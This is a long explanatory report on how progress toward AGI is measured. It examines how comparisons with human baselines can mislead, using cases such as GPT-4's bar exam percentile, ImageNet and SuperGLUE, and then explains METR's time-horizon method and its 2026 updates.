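# Measuring progress toward AGI without comparing machines to people

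## What progress toward AGI means and why people became the yardstick

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a handwriting reader, which handles only one. Most definitions set the required range and quality by what people can do. Under those definitions, progress toward AGI means closing the gap between machines and people. Developers, journalists and forecasters mostly report it that way, saying for example that a system has passed the average test-taker, matched an expert, or still trails a schoolchild at some puzzle.

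Other measures of progress are based on mathematical definitions of intelligence, how efficiently a system learns, how well it predicts text, or whether it has solved problems that nobody had solved before. Judging these measures requires some history and a few terms from the science of testing.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how new technology might upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. This first definition of AGI took people as its standard,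 although Gubrud expected real AI systems to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence" rather than passing through a point of equality with people.

The term spread by another route, when Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed it as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001 and says that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, puts it at "2002 or so" and recalls that the working title had been "Real AI". He had doubts about the new name, since no real system is totally general, but liked its echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, does not mention people. It requires some self-understanding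 and self-control, success with many kinds of hard problem in many settings, and the ability to learn to handle problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

Companies have mostly returned to defining AGI by comparison with people. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, set this beside Google's definition (AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks") and Microsoft's (the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks). The three differ on whether a machine must match people or beat them, and on whether all tasks count, or most, or only paid work. None specifies which people. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, with someone picked at random, or with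 an average over all of humanity, which would set very different thresholds. According to Lawfare, the US defence act that created a committee on the future of AI leaves AGI undefined, although an earlier version had referred to "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Because the threshold is so vague, some prominent computer scientists can argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have already reached it, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports.

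Researchers have been more willing to leave people out of their definitions. Fletcher and Khan quote Wang's 2019 definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Marcus Hutter define it by success at goals across many environments, and François Chollet by efficiency in acquiring skills. A search engine recalls more facts than any person, yet nobody calls it AGI, which is a fair argument for looking at adaptation rather than any single score. But a definition that leaves people out can still be a poor one. Leaked documents reportedly showed Microsoft and OpenAI tying AGI to $100 billion in profits, which measures business success rather than intelligence.

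### A vocabulary for measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark from which surveyors measured heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). A simple example is a set of 1,000 school mathematics problems, scored by the share of correct answers. Developers are supposed to keep such problems out of a system's training data. The scoring rule is the metric, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates it from the criterion, which is what the tester wants to know about. In this example, the metric is the share of correct answers and the criterion is mathematical skill. A tester who confuses the two can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

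Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, writes the usual benchmark score as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all tasks μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, R(π, μ) is the system's result on task μ, and p(μ) is the weight of each task. E is the expected value, used because a system may answer differently each time. Suppose a system solves 90% of arithmetic problems and 40% of planning problems. The same system scores 65% if the two are weighted equally, 80% if arithmetic carries four fifths of the weight, and 40% if the tester reports only the worst case.

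A human baseline is the score of a group of people on a benchmark. If 200 adults average 85% on the mathematics problems, the baseline is 85%, and a system that scores 71% is below it. Burnell and colleagues want the group to be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine, but many actual baselines fall far short of this standard.

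A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Something similar happened to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites show to keep out automated programs. As character recognition improved, designers had to distort the letters further or find other tasks. Psychologists often model the chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability and flattens near the top, where strong systems become hard to separate. In an illustration by Hernández-Orallo, a one-point gain in ability near the middle of the curve raises the chance of success from 55% to 84%. The same gain far above the question's difficulty raises it from 99.0% to 99.8%, a difference that a few badly worded questions could hide.

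Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. That ability is the "construct", which testers must infer because they cannot observe it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) contrasts "System X achieved a score of x%", an observation, with "System X demonstrates low arithmetic capability", a statement about a construct. Inferring the second kind of statement from the first can be badly wrong. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that recognised particular types of IQ question and applied a ready-made method to each. Hernández-Orallo reproduces its results, which averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human mean of 100, and ranged from 59 to 112.5. The tests did not measure in the program what they measure in people, and its creators were explicit that it was not intelligent.

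Scores can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. A norm-referenced measure places a system within a population. An IQ of 115, for example, means that someone did better than about 84% of adults, but it doesn't show which problems they can solve. A criterion-referenced measure uses a standard that stays the same however many others meet it, such as multiplying any two four-digit numbers correctly 99 times in 100. The distinction goes back to Glaser in 1963, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues for moving AI testing toward fixed standards. Norms need a stable population, and AI systems may not form one, since it is unclear whether training the same design on the same data always leads to similar systems. However, a fixed standard requires a much better understanding of the property being measured. That understanding is easy to get for multiplication, but getting it may be most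 of the difficulty in measuring intelligence.

It also matters which stage of a system's development a test applies to. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training raises the probability of "Paris". Post-training then teaches the model to do tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward successful behaviour, such as writing code that passes its tests. Benchmarks usually test the finished product, sometimes with tools attached. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

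### Four reasons for comparing machines with people

The most obvious reason people became the yardstick is that definitions of AGI such as OpenAI's and Google's refer to human performance. Anyone who accepts these definitions has to find out how people perform before saying how far a machine has to go. Forecasters adopted the same comparison. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) found that predictions were typically about "human-level AI" or some variant of it. He thought this was too limited because AI already far exceeded people in some areas, and systems that fall short of people, or are different from them, could still affect employment.

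Comparisons with people also spread more widely than most technical results because anyone can understand them. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene had passed the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Eugene had convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute exchanges. Hernández-Orallo considered the publicity preposterous because the result was not significantly different from earlier ones.

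Employers and regulators want to know whether a machine can do work that now takes a person. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Raw scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A score of 71% may be poor on a very easy test and extraordinary on a very hard one, and guessing gives 25% on questions with four options. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore calls for developers to report human performance statistics, with their uncertainty. Developers without a human baseline can instead explain why they lack one and provide another aid to interpretation, such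 as the scores of earlier models or a summary of expert judgments.

That alternative considerably weakens the case for using people as the yardstick. A raw score needs a reference point, but people are only one of several candidates. The argument from definitions doesn't apply to anyone who prefers a definition like Wang's. Employers still want to know whether a machine can replace a clerk, but that is a different question from how general its abilities are. Human terms are easy to understand, which is a good reason to present results that way, even if they were measured in some other way.

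### Target, unit and source

A measure can use people as its target, its unit or its source. They are the target when the goal is to match or outdo them, as in OpenAI's Charter. They are the unit when their scores define the scale. For example, testers set the adult mean at IQ 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, so an IQ score has no meaning without a population of adults. People are the source when the tasks or data come from human life. A test that psychologists devised for people, for example, usually assumes that whoever takes it can read the instructions. These are working categories for this report, not an established taxonomy.

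Removing people from one role in a measure often leaves them in others. Suppose chess programs play only one another and receive Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. No person is the target, and no person's score enters the unit. But people are still the source, because they invented chess and probably find it interesting because it is hard for them. The example also shows that the population in a norm-referenced measure can consist of programs instead of people.

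A fixed standard can still be defined by reference to people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) sets out scales for separate capabilities on which each level should correspond to a proportion of the whole distribution of human performance. The proposal responds to vague claims of "human-level" AI, and its use of people to define the units is deliberate.

### The wish for a measure without people

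Hernández-Orallo's survey, which began as a lecture in 2014, ends with a call for a "non-anthropocentric" way of evaluating AI's progress, one that does not measure everything against people. Its argument starts from two old definitions of AI. John McCarthy defined it as making intelligent machines, and Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Testing had followed Minsky's definition, and by that standard machines had done impressively, surpassing people at calculation in the nineteenth century and at chess in the 1990s. But in Hernández-Orallo's view, none of the existing tests could show whether current systems were more intelligent than earlier ones.

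As a remedy, the survey proposes "universal psychometrics", a programme of tests for any person, animal or machine in which the difficulty of each task is computed from the task itself, not from how many people fail it. An early trial gave the same test to people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. The results were consistent within each group but did not show the actual difference between the two. Hernández-Orallo plausibly blames the trial's many simplifications, but researchers recognised the result as wrong because they already knew that people were far more capable. The survey concedes that nobody can validate such a test as a test of intelligence without a comparison with people or animals.

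*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda based on a survey of experts, also suggests a new discipline that would do for machines what psychometrics does for people, without being tied to human traits. It calls how best to evaluate overall AI progress "perhaps the most important and most challenging question" in forecasting the field. The experts were less enthusiastic, and gave the question 3.93 out of 5 for importance, barely above the average of 3.83, and 3.0 for feasibility, below the average of 3.35. The idea of a discipline like psychometrics got only 3.0 for importance. Among methods, by contrast, combining benchmark results into metrics for comparison with people got 4.2, one of the highest scores. Only twelve people completed the scoring, and only five to eight rated the last two items, so the scores are only a hint of what forecasters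 thought practical at the time.

In 2026 Burnell and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. They proposed measuring, for each of ten mental faculties, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms.

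## How comparisons with people mislead

By convention, machine learning researchers call a problem "solved" once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026). The argument from such a result to progress toward AGI has more steps than it seems to:

1. The model outscores people on test T.
2. Those people were a fair sample of the right population, and the testers tested them properly.
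3. T measures the same ability, A, in the people and in the model.
4. So the model has A at a human level.
5. So AGI is nearer.

The last step also depends on the unstated assumption that a machine with human-level A probably has many other abilities too. Some of the best-known comparisons have gone wrong at several of these points.

### The choice of people

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the top-10% figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found a matching figure in a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

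Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and only 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, so any given score looks better beside theirs. Martínez kept GPT-4's 298 points and changed only the comparison group, with these results:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
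|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and worked out its spread from a pass rate, using σ = (x − μ)/z. Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations between them. On the resulting curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, which puts 270 about half a standard deviation below the mean and makes σ about 35 points. About 62% score below 298. Out of every 100 first-timers, then, 69 pass, and 62 − 31 = 31 of those score lower than GPT-4 did. Since 31/69 is 45%, GPT-4 comes out slightly below the middle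 of the people who qualify as lawyers. (The paper's abstract says 48th percentile, but its table and this arithmetic both give 45th.)

The right comparison group depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with legal work should compare it with people who passed. Someone interested in how it compares with new law graduates should use first-time candidates. It's hard to think of a question for which the February candidates are the right group. A representative sample of adults, few of whom have studied law, would presumably have put GPT-4 close to the top. A tester could therefore have reported almost any percentile from the 45th upward for the same answers, depending on the group chosen.

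VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion. The score of 298 is somewhat doubtful, because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays did not report using an official marking scheme or being trained to mark bar exams. If the score is sound, GPT-4 was 28 points above the usual pass mark, regardless of who else sat the exam.

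### How testers test people

Even a well-chosen group of people can produce a misleading baseline. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which programs in its best-known competition had to sort into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2015, researchers compared their model with the usual figure for human error, 5.1%, and announced that it was the first to surpass human-level performance.

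Hardt and Recht explain in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that this 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, got 12% wrong. If the organisers had used the second person's error rate as the baseline, machines would have "surpassed humans" sooner.

Much of people's difficulty came from the labels. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 118 breeds of dog, and *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to ask untrained people to choose from the whole list. Hardt and Recht describe a later study that tested people more carefully, with help from the American Kennel Club on the hardest dogs. It found that only models from 2020 had matched the best human labeller. That person's error rate was below 1% on the 590 object categories, better than even the best models,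 and below 1.3% on all categories except dogs. The 2015 comparison had therefore partly measured how well someone knew dog breeds and a long list of labels.

The scoring also put machines at a disadvantage. About a fifth of the photographs in one part of ImageNet contain objects from several categories. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites earlier work which found that accepting only one label per photograph underestimated the machines' accuracy.

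Researchers can measure the accuracy of particular people under particular conditions, so Hardt and Recht may go too far in doubting that "human accuracy" is a valid construct. But the result describes only those people and conditions, and a headline about "humans" leaves both out. Comparisons between machines were more reliable. When researchers built a new ImageNet test by the original procedure, every model's accuracy fell substantially, but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.

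SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of English understanding, and by 2023 the leading systems had beaten its human baseline on six of them. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that on almost every task, people had answered only a small part of the test, while the systems answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total, and scored 89.0%. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 3 points. The 95% margin is therefore roughly 6 points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily have been due to chance.

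The way testers combine answers can matter even more. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score came from a majority vote among several people, but on one it was an average of individual scores. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their average score is 80%, but a majority of them will be right on 94% of questions. A system that scores 88% would therefore beat the human score if testers used the average, but not if they used the majority vote.

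Declerck and colleagues also found that pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and suggest that low pay made some people careless, which is plausible, though they did not test it. They showed that some of the official answers were wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true". On a question like this, a system that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers may outscore a careful reader.

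In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues measured how often this disagreement occurs. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, the figure was 45%, which is worse than guessing. Participants rated each option on a sliding scale instead of picking one, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a model that matched the official answers 90% of the time on such a test would look superhuman, even though it had mainly learned to agree with the people who wrote them.

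Papers that introduce tests asking models questions about pictures often say little or nothing about how people do on them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 such papers, covering the benchmarks in the testing toolkit VLMEvalKit as of January 2026. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues say that the original studies may have been careful, but that nobody can tell from the papers.

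Researchers measured how much viewing time and question order affect people's scores, using 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks, each cut down to two possible answers. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for most eye movements, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the picture or only after it. In the online study, people who had only a glimpse scored 66.9% when the question came afterwards and 68.7% when it came first. With unlimited time, they scored 75.8% when the question came afterwards and 81.0% when it came first. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the hardest condition (a glimpse, then the question), but only 6 beat them in the easiest (the question, then unlimited time).

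Few benchmark designers would give people only 80 milliseconds, so the swing from 13 models to 6 probably exaggerates how misleading these comparisons usually are. But the order of question and picture made a 5-point difference even when people had unlimited time, and a designer could easily choose either order without mentioning it. The number of possible answers mattered more, with human accuracy falling by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues restored the original options on a subset of the questions.

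A baseline can also be too high for the conditions in which others use it. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in the new study scored only 60.6% even in the easiest condition. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the new study used a sample of the questions and a different answer format, and its participants could not zoom in. A model that scored 80% on V\* would be far below the published human score but far above the one from the new study.

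Testers' choices also affect how machines score. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions and simply asked it to answer them, it got 70.9% right. With worked examples and more detailed instructions, it got 79.5% right. Among people who passed the exam, that improvement would raise it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on this part.

### Performance and competence

Even when the people are well chosen and well tested, a test may measure one thing in them and another in the machine. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone explains this using Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when asked to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as though they knew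 nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that unsupported things fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Comparisons with people can also make machines look less capable than they are. Some image classifiers confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", and researchers took this as evidence that the classifiers process images quite differently from people. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "black and white stripes". Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, showing them the noise with the machine's label and one or more others from the list. People chose the machine's label more often than chance. This doesn't prove that the classifiers see as people do,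 but it suggests that some of their answers looked absurd because they had to choose from the list.

Overrating machines is probably more common than underrating them in reports of progress. In one standard language task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. BERT, a language model from 2018, achieved what looked like near-human accuracy. Researchers then found, as Declerck and colleagues recount, that on several datasets for this task a program could do surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. Many of the second sentences came from paid workers, who tended to write contradictions by adding a negative word. A system could learn that negative words usually meant "contradiction" without comparing the sentences. When researchers wrote new items on which such shortcuts failed, BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below. On the original test,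 a program that only spotted a few words could have scored as well as a person who understood the sentences.

The bar exam has a milder version of this problem. Human candidates can't bring books, so the exam partly tests their memory. Martínez argues that GPT-4 was in effect taking it "open-book", because its training had compressed a huge amount of text into the model. Human candidates also draw on what they have read, but the exam's designers relied on law being hard to memorise, and it was much less hard for GPT-4.

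Firestone recommends three kinds of adjustment to separate competence from performance. First, testers can give machines human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When one team required the changes to fool classifiers that viewed pictures through a model of the human retina, the changed pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly. Second, testers can give people a machine's limits, as with the noise patterns. Third, they can adapt the task to people and machines separately. People can recognise a fragment of a picture until it shrinks below a certain size, and then they fail abruptly. Machines also fail abruptly when the fragments suit them. They had seemed to get worse gradually because the researchers had picked fragments that suited people.

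Some differences remain after these adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Neither blurred vision nor the choice of labels could explain this, since people and networks alike had only "same" and "different" to choose from. Firestone reasonably concluded that those networks, which date from before 2020, lacked the ability.

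Firestone also worries about a general standard of "human-likeness" that penalises anything unusual, and points out that a small child would probably score low on it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics rarely check how people would do on the same task, even when they examine the machine's failures closely.

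### From one test to general ability

A machine that really has one human-level ability may have few others. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that if a person can do one intellectually demanding task, we can safely assume they can do many more, but we can't safely assume this of a machine.

Comparisons with people mislead partly for a statistical reason. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.6 among adults. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the mean, the best straight-line prediction of someone's score on the second test is 0.6 times their score on the first. Someone 2 standard deviations above average on the first should be about 1.2 above average on the second, which is better than about 88% of adults. But that correlation describes adults, who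 have similar brains and have mostly been to school. It doesn't apply to a pocket calculator, which would get the top score in arithmetic and zero in reading. A tester who assumes that a machine's score on a human exam implies the same other abilities it would in a person is using a correlation from a population that doesn't include the machine.

Firestone lists some failures of this assumption from before 2020. A system that beat champion quiz players placed Toronto in the United States, and programs that easily solved college-level mathematics problems could fail to add up seven ones. GPT-4's exam results in 2023 were also uneven. Its bar exam essays scored at the 69th percentile of February candidates. On essay-based exams for American school pupils, OpenAI reported that it scored between the 14th and 44th percentiles in English language and between the 8th and 22nd in English literature.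 A person who wrote better legal essays than two thirds of the candidates would be unlikely to place in the bottom quarter of school pupils in English literature. Either the bar exam essays were marked too generously, as Martínez suspects, or GPT-4's skill at one kind of writing did not carry over to the other. Both explanations are reasons not to infer general writing ability from the bar exam.

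Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, suggests that animals are more even in their abilities because they evolve under pressure from everything in their environment, while artificial systems succeed mainly where their designers intended. This description of artificial systems fits a chess program better than a modern language model, which learns from text on almost every subject. A high score on one test is probably much better evidence of other abilities in a language model than in a chess program. Finding out how much better requires data on machines, not data on how human abilities go together.

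### What better baselines would repair

Perhaps these comparisons mislead only because researchers have been careless, and better baselines would solve the problem. Cowley, Natter and colleagues proposed *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* in 2022, and Wei and colleagues called for more rigorous human baselines in 2025.

Their recommendations overlap a good deal with those of others. People and machines should get the same questions, with the same possible answers and scoring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Declerck and colleagues want testers to train and pay participants properly, and to publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline. For questions about pictures, Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question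 first and giving people as long as they like. Where small details matter, people should be able to zoom in, or the report should say that the screen limited them.

These measures would largely fix bad testing. They would have revealed the single labeller behind ImageNet's 5.1% and the 100 questions behind the BoolQ baseline. They would also help with sampling by making it obvious when a comparison group consisted mostly of people who had failed before. They can't be used to determine which population is the right one, because that depends on what someone wants to know. Grading tasks by how long people take has the same problem, because experts and novices take different amounts of time.

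Better human baselines are less useful for showing that a test measures the same ability in people and machines. Testing both under the same conditions removes some of the obstacles Firestone describes, and checking the official answers removes others. But even if a thousand well-paid people had taken BERT's test, BERT could still have used the negative words to pick the right answers. Researchers discovered this shortcut by changing the test, and more data on people would not have revealed it.

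Ying and colleagues propose going beyond average scores and distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's doubts, disagreements and typical mistakes. They say that tests of whether a system is human-like should take their official answers from people's actual responses. Shared mistakes give some evidence about what a test measures. Kang and colleagues found that the most accurate models in their study tended to miss the same questions as people who viewed pictures at their own pace, even after allowing for accuracy. The agreement was modest, about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. Kang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

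Resemblance to people is also a questionable goal for AGI. Ying and colleagues say their advice may not apply where the aim is to do better than people, as in proving theorems, and that copying human mistakes could be counterproductive there. A machine can be very capable without making mistakes like ours. The arguments for keeping people as the frame of reference for general intelligence don't depend on machines sharing human errors.

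Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much people achieve with an AI system's help instead, and to keep tests of the system alone as a cheap first check. Measuring people's results with AI is useful for anyone deciding how to use it at work, but it is a poor guide to how general the system's own abilities are, because the results depend partly on the people.

Better human baselines do not justify inferring many abilities from one. With a perfect baseline for the bar exam, researchers would know exactly how GPT-4 compared with any group of lawyers on that exam, but they still could not predict its marks in English literature. To do that, they would need to know how abilities correlate in machines, which they can learn only by testing many machines on many tasks.

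## Human working time as a unit of difficulty

Some of these problems become smaller when researchers use people to measure how difficult tasks are instead of to set a score for machines to beat. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, does this with its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given probability. (An agent is an AI model plus software that lets it use tools and work through many steps.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. Its unit is hours of skilled human work, but it sets no human score as a target. METR publishes who it timed, under what conditions and how it treated failures. This is probably the most careful comparison with people in wide use, so careless testing is unlikely to explain its remaining problems.

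### From timed people to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
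2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve for each agent: p = σ(β · (log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies h and β, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

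Suppose four programmers try a task. Three finish, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up. The cube root of 30 × 60 × 120 is 60, so METR would record the task as one hour long and ignore the failure. After an agent has attempted this task and many others, suppose the best curve has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. It predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
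|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

For 80% success, β · (log h − log t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The task must then be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes long. In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) notes that an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because success on long tasks flattens the curve and lowers its predictions for short ones.

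METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon succeeds about 50% of the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of roughly 2 hours 17 minutes, which was its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. And 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each.

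By this measure, the horizon of the best models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best models had nearly saturated the suite. In January METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but only five of those 31 had measured human times. In early March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), though Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that figure literally. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. Later that month METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller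 effect on earlier ones. From May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They computed a capability index and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days.

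*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that the update added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The human times for these very long tasks are estimates, as were many of those in the previous suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the previous suite's tasks because it had no timings or had judged them invalid, for instance because too few people succeeded.

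Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the researchers considered none of them useful, though METR's own wording, "borderline-useful", is milder. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing tests is part of AI research, so these results are relevant to how much AI can speed up that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question directly.

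The full title of the November update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's earlier work shows part of the reason, which is that models complete nearly all the tasks that people have been timed on, and longer tasks are expensive to time. The judgment tasks are also hard to score because no program can mark a philosophical argument. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers train models most effectively on the kind of task that is easiest to test. A horizon from checkable tasks therefore probably overstates what the same model can do elsewhere. In other work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

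### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

If the programmers METR timed all took twice as long as typical professionals, every task would look twice as long as it should, and so would every model's horizon. The doubling time would not change, because on a logarithmic scale all the points would move up by the same distance and the line through them would keep its slope.

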